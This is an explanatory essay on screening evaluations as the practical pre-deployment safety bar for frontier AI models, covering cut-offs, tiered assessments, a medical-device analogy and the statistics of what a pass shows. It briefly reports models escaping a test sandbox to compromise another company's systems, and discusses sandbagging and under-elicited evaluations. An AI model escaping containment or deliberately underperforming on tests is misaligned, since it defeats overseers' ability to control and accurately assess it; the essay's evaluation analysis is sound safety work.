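# Screening evaluations as the de facto pre-deployment safety standard for frontier AI models

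## What a screening evaluation is

A screening evaluation, or screen, is a quick, cheap test that a developer or a government runs on a new AI model to find out whether it needs closer study before it goes into use. Models that score below a chosen mark go ahead without that study. Specialists examine the rest, and may spend weeks working out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Their work costs too much to repeat for every model, so the screen comes first, and many models never get the closer study.

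### Frontier models and deployment

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Because the definition includes models that only might have such capabilities, somebody has to test a particular model to find out whether it does. People in the field also use "frontier" as a relative term for models that match or beat the best existing ones, and call models that lag some way behind "sub-frontier" or "pre-frontier".

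The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported in June 2025 that consensus was emerging on three dangers to screen for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or improve themselves faster than anyone can govern them.

"Deployment" covers more than a public launch. A company can run a model internally for its own engineers, or give access to a few trusted partners or outside testers. It can offer the model to the public through an app while keeping the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) on its own servers. It can also publish the weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run the model, retrain it and remove its protections. A company can patch or withdraw a model on its own servers, but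 it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

Even internal use of a model isn't always safe. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A screening evaluation run just before public release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident.

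### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do in one of these fields. It does not measure whether the model would do it unprompted or how much harm would follow. The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts tests by method and by purpose. The methods are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that software usually marks; red-teaming, in which people, often experts, probe the model as an attacker would; and controlled trials, in which one group of people works with the model and another works without it.

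The taxonomy mainly distinguishes evaluations of capability from evaluations of safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, restricted access and protection of the weights. In a "maximal capability evaluation", testers look for the most the model can do before the developer adds safeguards. In a "safeguard evaluation", they check what still gets through afterwards. Confusing the two leads to bad mistakes. For example, a model that refuses every question about viruses will score zero on a virology test, even though it may know a great deal of virology. The taxonomy also includes uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as web search. The gap between the groups gives some indication of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what other tools already make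 possible.

How much a model can do in a test depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, better settings, extra training on the subject (fine-tuning), ways around the model's refusals, and "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools such as internet access or queries it repeatedly. The Institute acknowledges that it is a long way from being able to claim that it draws out as much as a well-motivated actor might. Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities if they tune it on the same tasks they later score. METR, a research organisation that designs such tests, allows a small, experienced team about a month for a reasonable level of elicitation in its *autonomy evals guide*, so a screen that takes a few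 days can include only a little of this work.

Elicitation matters most for a rule-out, which is a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A rule-out is harder to get than the opposite finding, for which one clear success may be enough. In the method described in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, testers first find a task that the dangerous capability requires, so that a model that cannot do the task very likely lacks the capability. They then show that the model fails the task even after a serious attempt to make it succeed, using methods that a malicious actor with the weights might use, such as fine-tuning on harmful tasks, the best available prompts and tools, and perhaps several copies working together. METR also says that developers can sometimes argue that a model lacks a capability because it is generally weaker than another model that has already been evaluated,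 and many screens rely on this argument.

### The cut-off and the capability threshold

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. Developers mostly define these thresholds in words. A model crosses the biology threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they have. This threshold includes no number, and no benchmark can settle whether a model has crossed it. In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words like "significant" and "material" leave developers to judge how much help is too much.

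A cut-off is the score on a screen above which a model goes to a full assessment. It is a proxy for the capability threshold, and it can be a poor one. Suppose biologists estimate that a model able to coach a novice through making a pathogen would score about 75% on a test of laboratory know-how, and the developer sets its cut-off at 50%. A model that scores 60% goes to full assessment and may well turn out to be harmless. The 25 points between the cut-off and the biologists' estimate are a safety margin, which allows for errors in the test and for whatever people later get the model to do with better tools.

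METR recommends that developers past the pre-frontier stage publish two kinds of score. "Early warning thresholds" are scores below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the capability threshold. "Hazardous capability indicators" are the developer's best estimate of how a model that had reached the threshold would score.

### What makes a test a screen

A screening evaluation is a test whose result is used to decide whether to examine a model further. The same set of biology questions can be a screen or something else, depending on how the score is used. It is an ordinary benchmark if the developer publishes the score in a table to show off a new model, and a screen if a score above the cut-off sends the model to specialists. It can also be one piece of evidence in a full assessment, alongside expert red-teaming and a trial with human volunteers. A safeguard test is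 instead used to decide whether the protections are good enough for a model that may need them.

Training-compute thresholds are different from screening evaluations. They sort models by the amount of calculation used to train them, which developers can do without running any tests, even before training starts. So far, more compute has tended to produce more capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* presents compute as one of several possible triggers for direct evaluation. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, treats compute as at best an initial filter, since better algorithms can produce a dangerous model from less compute and many large models are benign. A year later, in the cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum suggested using compute to pick out which models deserve attention and then benchmarks to compare them with a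 reference model. Only the benchmark stage is a screening evaluation, because it is the only stage that tests what the model can do.

### Methods by cost and strength of evidence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report of April 2025, describes three common kinds of assessment. (The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists no newer edition.)

| Assessment | What testers do | Time and cost | Why a low result is reassuring |
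|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe enough to release | Days; mostly automated | The new model is weaker than one already thought safe |
| Bottleneck | Test a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and severe harm | A few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold, longer if the results worry anyone | At least one serious obstacle remains |
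| Threat simulation | Run a large part of an attack in a safe stand-in, for example with novices who do or don't have the model | Extremely resource-intensive; not feasible for every model | The model adds little even in a realistic setting |

In principle, these assessments form a sequence. If a relative comparison cannot clear a model, the model goes to a bottleneck assessment and, if no bottleneck remains, to a threat simulation. In practice, developers often run the assessments in parallel. They do most of their screening with the relative comparison, but some models get only a lighter check. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators, such as the science benchmark GPQA, typically skip the formal assessments because "this early screening itself serves as sufficient evidence of lower risk".

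The comparison is most reliable when a model is far below a worrying level of capability, because even a large measurement error wouldn't change the conclusion. Near a threshold, a gain of a few points on a benchmark can hide real progress towards danger. Old benchmarks may also miss a qualitatively new ability, like operating a computer, so the Forum wants subject experts to look at such cases separately. It adds that developers may choose to send too many models for further study rather than too few, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

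The AI Security Institute uses a similar tiered process, which it describes as a work in progress, for the British government's own testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a relevant increase in capability, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming. If the increase is large, or the second stage produces a worrying result, staff conduct full red-teaming and possibly human trials over several weeks.

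The Institute is less willing than the Forum to rely on the lightest tests. It rates them as low in accuracy, warns against strong claims based on automated testing alone, and considers it an open scientific question how far they can replace more intensive tests. The Forum represents the companies that would have to pay for the slower tests, so its claim of "sufficient evidence" calls for some caution. But much of the difference is probably due to scope, since the Forum's remark concerns models well behind the frontier and the Institute has concentrated on models at the frontier.

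### A worked example: METR's template

METR wrote its METR template for developers in exactly that position, whose models trail the frontier. It is an undated draft, which the Forum's April 2025 report already cites, with blanks for each company to fill in. "Pre-Frontier Measures" apply from the start and consist mainly of low-cost tests. "Frontier Measures" take over once a model no longer qualifies for the lighter treatment. To qualify, a model has to meet all of these conditions:

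- **General capability.** The model must score below a set of marks on broad benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR leaves the marks blank but places them conservatively below the state of the art of early 2024, and gives reference scores to steer by. GPT-4o, for instance, got 85.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 76.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH.
- **Pre-hazard scores.** The model must also score below a set of marks on cheap benchmarks closer to the dangers. On ProtocolQA, which has multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, a human expert gets 79% and GPT-4o 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench the average expert gets 38.4% and GPT-4o 20%. For cyberoffence METR suggests a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and for automated AI research a programming benchmark. The marks should lie well under the reference scores.
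- **Training data.** The developer must not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences. METR's only comment is that biological design tools may need extra evaluation, but the reason is easy to guess. A model trained on genomes could be hopeless at MMLU and still help somebody design a pathogen.

METR's names are misleading here. Its first two sets of marks, the "General Capability Threshold" and the "Pre-Hazard Thresholds", are both cut-offs. Its actual capability thresholds are the "Hazardous Capability Thresholds", which matter only under the Frontier Measures.

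Suppose a developer sets its ProtocolQA threshold at 45%. Its new model scores 50%, less than GPT-4o and far less than the human expert, and stays below every other threshold. That one result means the screening test can no longer clear the model, although nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Staff must notify the chief executive, the outside auditor and the rest of the organisation that the Frontier Measures take effect immediately. The developer must then try to rule out dangerous capabilities using prerequisite tasks and heavy elicitation, and an internal committee and a third party decide which ones it has ruled out. One of METR's example tests gives non-experts safe tasks that resemble weapons work, with and without the model. For any capability that the developer cannot rule out, it must put the matching safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can.

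If a model meets all the conditions, the developer declares it "safe to develop and deploy", at least with respect to catastrophic risk, and doesn't study it further. The AI Security Institute, however, considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that any system is safe. METR itself acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities.

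The verdict is defensible because it is restricted to developers well behind the frontier. Their models are weaker on every listed benchmark than systems people were already using in 2024, so the world has some experience of what such models do and don't make possible. This argument doesn't work for a developer at the frontier, because there is no stronger model with a known record. METR warns that even the stricter half of the template may be inadequate for the most advanced companies.

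A developer may also swap benchmarks or change the cut-off scores, provided a committee approves the change at least two weeks ahead and the company publishes it when it takes effect. Some such rule is unavoidable because benchmarks become outdated, but it also lets a company lawfully raise the cut-off when its next model is about to fail.

### Two hard cases

An evaluation is a screen only if a decision depends on its result. A developer that runs a biology benchmark on every new model, publishes the score, and releases the model whatever the score is isn't screening, even if the test is quick, cheap and about a dangerous capability. A score can delay a launch under Amazon's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Amazon's testers report any result above a critical threshold to senior leadership, who must approve the protective measures before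 deployment and who review the safeguard tests as part of a go/no-go decision.

A test counts as a screen if a different result would have changed what happened next, even when every model so far has passed. This can be very hard to establish from outside, because a company that ignores its tests leaves the same public record as one whose models all pass.

An expensive test used to decide whether to do further testing is harder to classify. METR (2024) proposed a protocol for evaluating risks from autonomous AI systems on a budget of a few million dollars, and described it as relatively cheap, which is true compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If a developer ran the protocol solely to decide whether to commission a still larger study with human volunteers, it would function as a screen. But screens merit their own category because developers may base a large decision on a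 small amount of evidence, and a multimillion-dollar test with serious elicitation supplies a good deal of evidence. A screening evaluation therefore has to be both decisive and cheap compared with the full assessment it might let the developer skip, regardless of the cost of training. By that standard, METR's protocol is a full assessment, even if a larger one might follow. The distinction isn't sharp. The AI Security Institute's middle tier, which involves a week or two of manual work and some expert red-teaming, helps decide whether the top tier follows, and one could reasonably classify it either way.

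## How a test becomes a de facto standard

A de facto standard is the threshold that decides outcomes in practice, whatever the written rules say. Suppose a motorway has a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, most people drive at 72, and the police stop nobody below 80. The legal requirement is 65 and the common practice is 72, but the de facto standard is 80, because drivers face consequences only above that speed.

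The same distinctions apply to frontier AI. A legal requirement is a duty that a regulator or court can enforce. A published technical standard describes how to do something properly, and companies may choose whether to follow it. One example is AEF-1, which lists "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, such as sufficient technical access to the system (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). A test is common practice if most developers run it, even if no decision depends on the result.

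### Four conditions

Screening evaluations are the de facto safety standard for releasing frontier models if four things are true:

1. Release decisions turn on them.
2. Most leading developers use comparable ones.
3. Outsiders accept a pass as sufficient.
4. Deeper study is rare once a model has passed.

A release decision depends on a screening test if a bad score would delay or restrict the launch, or at least prompt further investigation. Companies do use capability tests this way, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

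For screens to be comparable, a model that one company clears should usually pass at another, even if the tests differ. Otherwise each company is following its own rule rather than an industry standard. Such agreement is far from guaranteed, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes company safety frameworks as varying substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

Acceptance by outsiders is the hardest of the four to observe. Charnock and colleagues report that companies increasingly use results from external evaluations to show governments and other stakeholders that a model is safe enough to deploy. This is evidence of what companies offer as proof, but much weaker evidence that anyone accepts it. A government that doesn't object may be satisfied with the score, or it may lack the power to ask for anything else.

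The relevant measure of deeper study is how many models get a full assessment after passing a screen by scoring below the cut-off. Counting full assessments across all models would mislead, because screens are meant to select the models above the cut-off for further study. The conditions for a de facto standard can also hold for some models and not others. A company might release a small model on the strength of a few benchmarks but spend months assessing its flagship.

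### Why screens might become the bar

The causal argument is that time pressure can make a screening test the standard without anyone deciding that it should be. Companies release models on short schedules, and full assessments are slow and expensive, so a screening score may be the main evidence about a particular danger on release day. Outsiders are more willing to settle for a score because it is easy to compare with a rival's and easy to defend to a board or a minister. Lawmakers who need a rule then write existing company practice into law. After that, a developer gains little from studying a passing model further.

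Each of these premises is open to dispute.

#### Release schedules are short

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety evaluators days to test new models, down from six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a tester from that report who called the change reckless. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, later collected the published figures. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked its work. METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate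 for most evaluations.

A short access period can rule out evaluations that take longer to develop. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic launched the model without one.

But companies set their own schedules and can lengthen them. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks testing it, compared with six days for o1-preview a year earlier, so testing windows haven't consistently shrunk. These figures also cover only outside testers. Developers can test their own models throughout training, and many models are missing from miclchen's list because nobody published a duration. The evidence for short schedules is therefore much stronger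 for outside testing than for in-house testing.

Competition makes it hard for one laboratory to test for longer than its rivals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, argues that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, others have a market incentive to do the same. A laboratory that added two months of testing on its own would lose customers to its rivals.

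#### Full assessments are slow and costly

Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic evaluations need qualified participants or a lot of computing power, and that the tests may themselves create security risks in fields that touch on national security. Few organisations have the expertise and equipment to do rigorous outside evaluations. Even a successful study can quickly become outdated. For example, in August 2026 CSIS cited a 153-participant laboratory trial of models from mid-2025, which found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage biological task.

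A screen may be only the first step in a safety standard. Doctors can use a blood test to decide which patients need a scan without the test replacing the scan. Similarly, if developers screen every model and thoroughly study those above the cut-off, the standard is the whole sequence, and full assessments are rare because few models need one. This holds if the cut-off is low enough to catch the dangerous models and the full assessment happens before release. If either condition fails, most of the protection comes from the screen alone.

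Full assessments can also be scheduled independently of model releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot that METR ran during that period with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls a risk assessment of a single model at its public deployment "the current standard" and describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising. However, both the pilot and METR's preference concern the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' intentions. Periodic assessment might work less well for biological or cyber capabilities that appear with a particular new model.

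#### A score is easy to compare and defend

A company can compare a numerical score with last year's or a competitor's much more easily than it can compare an expert panel's long written judgement, especially when panel members disagree. How assessors are chosen and paid may also encourage numerical tests. Ziosi and colleagues cite Becerra Sandoval and Jing (2025), who found that when a developer selects and pays its assessor, this can favour fast, scalable, quantitative methods over slower investigations.

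Two companies' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because small differences in prompting and implementation can change the results. CSIS wants evaluators to disclose the limits of their results and stop presenting surface-level scores as complete measures of risk. These criticisms weaken the screen as evidence, but they do less to weaken the explanation of how it became a standard, because people often rely on poor numbers when they are convenient.

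Saturation is a bigger problem for the argument, because a screen can't distinguish between new models once they all exceed its cut-off. CSIS cites the AI Security Institute's 2025 finding that frontier models had overtaken expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. If a developer sets its cut-off below the expert score, as METR's template recommends, every model that beats the experts gets flagged. The developer might then send them all to full assessment, or assume that they are all dangerous and add safeguards. In both cases, release depends on something other than the screen.

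The developer could also make the screen decisive again by changing it, as METR's template allows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer of coding models that may, with its board's approval, raise its threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread without significant catastrophic risk. A saturated screen can therefore keep its role, but somebody has to choose a new threshold, and that choice may matter more than any later score.

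#### Rules tend to adopt what already exists

In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* raised the possibility that governments would fold companies' voluntary safety policies into regulation. By the end of that year, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 had both built on developers' own frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out. American courts could have a similar effect without any new law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that judges may treat a voluntary document, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of what a reasonable company would do.

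Yet rule-makers can ask for more than companies currently do. The EU's 20 business days are longer than nearly all the recent windows that miclchen lists. Courts can also ask for more, as they did in the 1932 tugboat case that *Catastrophic Liability* discusses. The tugs had no working radios to receive a storm warning, and neither did most of their competitors' tugs. The owners still lost, because the court judged them by reasonable practice rather than common practice. An AI company whose screen matched everyone else's could lose the same way, but only after someone had been harmed.

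Companies may also do more than the rules require. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* credits frontier laboratories with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law demanded, including evaluation protocols and capability thresholds. But it objects that the laboratories define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and revise their commitments unilaterally. Extra testing can make a release safer, but it raises the de facto standard only if a bad result would stop or change the release and the company can't quietly drop the tests when they become inconvenient.

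### The 510(k) route for medical devices

In American medical device regulation, a light review became the usual route to market. Before 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally didn't review devices before they went on sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year sorted devices into three risk classes. Makers of the riskiest devices, in Class III, were to obtain premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Makers of other devices had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing them, under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and show that the new device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate.

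In 1990 Congress allowed manufacturers to use newer predicates, including devices that had themselves been cleared through 510(k), so a company could now justify a device by comparing it with another that had qualified by comparison. In 1997 Congress exempted most Class I devices from the process and told the FDA to ask for only the "least burdensome" evidence on new technology.

The 510(k) route's share of devices depends on which devices are counted. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an FDA-commissioned review, put it at about one-third of all devices entering the market. Another 67% were exempt from premarket review, and only 1% went through premarket approval, so well over nine in ten of the devices that were reviewed took the 510(k) route. The 2018 *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D. and Jeff Shuren, M.D.* left out exempt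 devices and counted 3,173 devices that took the route in 2017, or 82% of those the FDA cleared or approved that year.

The 510(k) route is still dominant. *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities*, from the consultancy Emergo by UL, gives approximate 2025 counts of 3,238 clearances under 510(k) and 41 original premarket approvals. It also counts 2,210 supplements to premarket approvals, which mostly cover changes to devices the FDA has already approved. With all supplements included, the 510(k) share of authorisations falls to about 57%.

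The Institute of Medicine's explanation for the popularity of the 510(k) route is largely consistent with the causal argument. The route was cheaper and faster than premarket approval for both manufacturers and the FDA, and fewer controls applied after the device went on sale, which encouraged companies to prefer it. Novelty rarely disqualified a device. Of the submissions with new technological characteristics that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, it found 99.5% substantially equivalent.

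The Institute's main criticism was that 510(k) clearance did not establish safety. The chain of comparisons began with devices on the market before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed, so a new device could be just as safe as its predicate without anyone knowing how safe that was. The FDA's device centre said the program aimed to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but the Institute found that Congress had never given it that purpose. The Institute concluded that the process couldn't become a real test of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to an earlier device, and recommended replacing it. It saw no public-health crisis and didn't claim that any particular device was unsafe, but it found that the available information couldn't support a confident conclusion either way.

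The FDA disagreed about the remedy. In a press release issued the same day (FDA, 2011), Jeffrey Shuren, the head of its device centre, said that the process "should not be eliminated" and that devices had a strong record of safety and effectiveness. The FDA also invited public comments in a Federal Register notice, *Center for Devices and Radiological Health 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), without endorsing any of the Institute's conclusions.

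The FDA kept the 510(k) route but made it more demanding. Gottlieb and Shuren reported that the average submission had grown from 475 pages in 2009 to 1,185. They also reported that since 2012 the agency had moved 1,477 devices, including metal-on-metal hip implants and vaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, into the highest risk class so that companies could no longer use them as predicates. Nearly 20% of clearances at the time still relied on a predicate more than ten years old. Shuren (2023) wrote in *FDA Continues to Take Steps to Strengthen the Premarket Notification [510(k)] Program* that submissions increasingly needed clinical data. But the route typically doesn't require clinical trials proving safety and effectiveness, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026).

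The closest counterpart in AI is the Frontier Model Forum's relative-capability assessment, in which a developer clears a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. If the developer cleared the earlier model by comparison too, the new result depends on a series of judgements, and an error in an early one affects the later ones.

### Where the comparison fails

By law, a manufacturer can't sell a device that needs 510(k) clearance until the FDA grants it, whereas AI companies mostly run their own screens, and pre-release testing by the US government is voluntary. The 510(k) process resembles a de facto standard only in that people tend to treat clearance as a finding of safety, though the statute never made it one.

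Device law also sorts products by type, so high-risk devices generally need premarket approval however well they compare with an older product. A screening evaluation sorts models by their scores, so a poor test can let a dangerous model into the less demanding route. A device has a stated intended use, which must match its predicate's, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and some users will look for the harmful ones.

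How long a predecessor has been in use also matters. The Institute of Medicine was somewhat reassured that doctors had used the old devices for decades, and commenters on the FDA's 2018 proposals defended old predicates on similar grounds. A frontier model's predecessor may have been public for only a few months, and its record provides no evidence about abilities that only the new model has.

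## What a pass does and does not show

A pass on a screening evaluation is a negative test result, like a negative blood test. How much a pass shows depends on the screen's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models it flags for full assessment, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless models that pass. A model is "dangerous" here if it has reached the capability threshold, whatever its score.

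The chance that a model is dangerous despite passing depends on both numbers and on the share of tested models that are dangerous.

### The chance that a passing model is dangerous

Suppose developers screen 100 models with a test that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 10 of the models are dangerous, the screen flags 9 and misses 1. Of the 90 harmless models, 72 pass and 18 go to a full assessment that they do not need. So 73 models pass, and 1 of them (1.4%) is dangerous.

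Now suppose 50 of the 100 are dangerous. The same screen misses 5 of them and passes 40 of the 50 harmless models, so 5 of the 45 passing models (11%) are dangerous. With 80 dangerous models it gets worse still:

| Dangerous models among the 100 | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 73 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 11% |
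| 80 | 8 | 24 | 33% |

The test is the same in every row, but a pass is weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold when more of the models reach it. A cheap screen is therefore easier to defend for developers well behind the frontier, whose models should rarely be dangerous.

The table probably overstates how well the screen works, because it assumes 90% sensitivity throughout. A model far above the threshold is easy to flag, but one just above it will score about the same as one just below it. When the field as a whole is close to a threshold, many models will be just above it.

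A screen that misses most cases can still be right about most of the people it clears. *Beyond the ACE Score* (2025) reports how a questionnaire that counts adverse childhood experiences performed as a screen for depression, using data from a 2022 American health survey. With a cut-off of seven or more experiences, specificity was 95% but sensitivity was only 19%. Yet 83% of the people who screened negative didn't have depression. The figures imply that about 81% of the whole sample didn't have it, so a negative result was roughly two percentage points more accurate than assuming that nobody had depression. Similarly, an AI company could truthfully say that almost every model it had cleared turned out to be harmless, even if its screen caught almost nothing, as long as almost all models were harmless anyway.

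Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. In the first row of the table, 18 of the 27 flagged models are harmless, so two-thirds of the full assessments take weeks of specialists' time and find nothing. A developer in that position will be tempted to raise the cut-off.

The 90% and 80% are made up, and real figures would be hard to get at the moment. Measuring sensitivity requires a set of models already known to be dangerous, or at least full assessments of models that passed the screening, and developers seldom pay for those assessments.

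A screen's accuracy is easier to measure when there are many cases to screen. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 judge each of its own conversations right after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Even these figures measure only agreement with another classifier, so they leave out harmful conversations that both systems missed. A company that screens models has only a few models to screen each year, and it can check the screen's results only for the models it chose to study.

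### What a full assessment cannot recover

Suppose specialists catch 95% of the dangerous models that reach them. The screen sends them only 90% of dangerous models, so the two stages together catch 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If 50 models are dangerous, the screen misses 5, and the specialists miss a little over 2 of the remaining 45.

Hiring better specialists helps only with the second group. Even perfect specialists would leave the total at 90%, because they never see the models the screen missed. The second stage is mainly useful for clearing false alarms.

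A developer could address this by sending some passing models, chosen at random, to full assessment. In the example with 45 passes, 5 of them dangerous, assessing 9 at random would find about one dangerous model on average. It would also give the developer an estimate of the screen's sensitivity, though a rough one with so few models.

### Zero successes in sixty attempts

Some screens have a model attempt a hard task many times. Even 60 failures in 60 attempts don't prove that the model can't do the task.

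A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 4.6% chance of failing 60 times in a row (0.95^60). Sixty straight failures therefore rule out success rates above about 5% per attempt, with 95% confidence. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%, which statisticians often approximate by dividing three by the number of attempts. The true rate may well be zero, but 60 failures are also consistent with a rate of 3%.

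A 5% success rate matters a lot if the user can try again. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 10%, testers would need to see about 570 consecutive failures.

Retrying helps an attacker more if they can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer system can run each attempt and see whether it works, but a novice who asks 20 times for a laboratory procedure may not know which answer is right.

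The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker's attempts resemble the tester's. If the tester used one bad prompt 60 times, all 60 failures might have the same cause, and the odds would be quite different for an attacker with a better prompt.

### Weak elicitation

If testers don't draw out a model's full ability, the score is too low and a dangerous model can pass. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 50%, poor prompting that lowered a dangerous model's score by 30 points, from 75% to 45%, would let it pass. Gains in ability after release use up the same safety margin.

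A pass shows the least a model can do. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) consider a model that shows no dangerous capabilities and also refuses dangerous requests. Even this result, the most reassuring they consider, they call a lower bound on risk, because testers can't always elicit everything a model can do.

They also looked at which version of each model companies had tested, and found that few companies tested both the version with safeguards and the version without:

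- Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 used only the version with safeguards. Meanwhile, customers could fine-tune the model on Google's cloud service with no restriction on the data, which made the safeguards easy to remove.
- Meta described some cyber tests of Llama 3.1 as being "without guardrails", but the models still kept refusing.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often that version refused.
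- OpenAI did best, with detailed comparisons of its o1 model before and after safeguards.

These models are all from 2024, and the companies may do better now. But the Meta case shows how refusals can spoil a capability test without anyone intending it, and readers can't tell from the final score which failures were refusals.

One easy remedy is to read the transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on that model's system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model), says that Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had a model check them for refusals and "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance). Thezvi objects that such a check relies on the tested model giving itself away in its visible reasoning. That's fair for sandbagging, but much less so for ordinary refusals, which are usually obvious. Anthropic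 also acknowledged in the card that its test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically was "under-elicited" badly enough to undermine confidence in the result.

Outsiders usually can't tell how large the shortfall is. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that all three elicit too little of their models' capabilities and publish too little for anyone else to judge the effect. Its main complaint is that the models' results often look strong, yet the companies don't explain why those results indicate safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) considers current tests across the field not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

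### Tests that stand in for the threat

Even with perfect elicitation, a test may measure the wrong thing. A test is construct-valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Construct validity is a particular problem for dangerous-capability tests because nobody can ethically run the real event. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur building a biological weapon with AI. Testers can instead check whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

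In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) uses a quiz question to illustrate part of the gap between a test score and practical ability. Plenty of people who can't name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list that also offered London, Paris and Rome. In her biological example, a model looks for errors inserted into a published laboratory protocol. A good score is not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose experiment has failed for unknown reasons, though the two skills probably overlap. Batalis, a biochemist, doesn't think this makes the tests bad. She says that, like any other laboratory experiment, they support some claims and leave others open.

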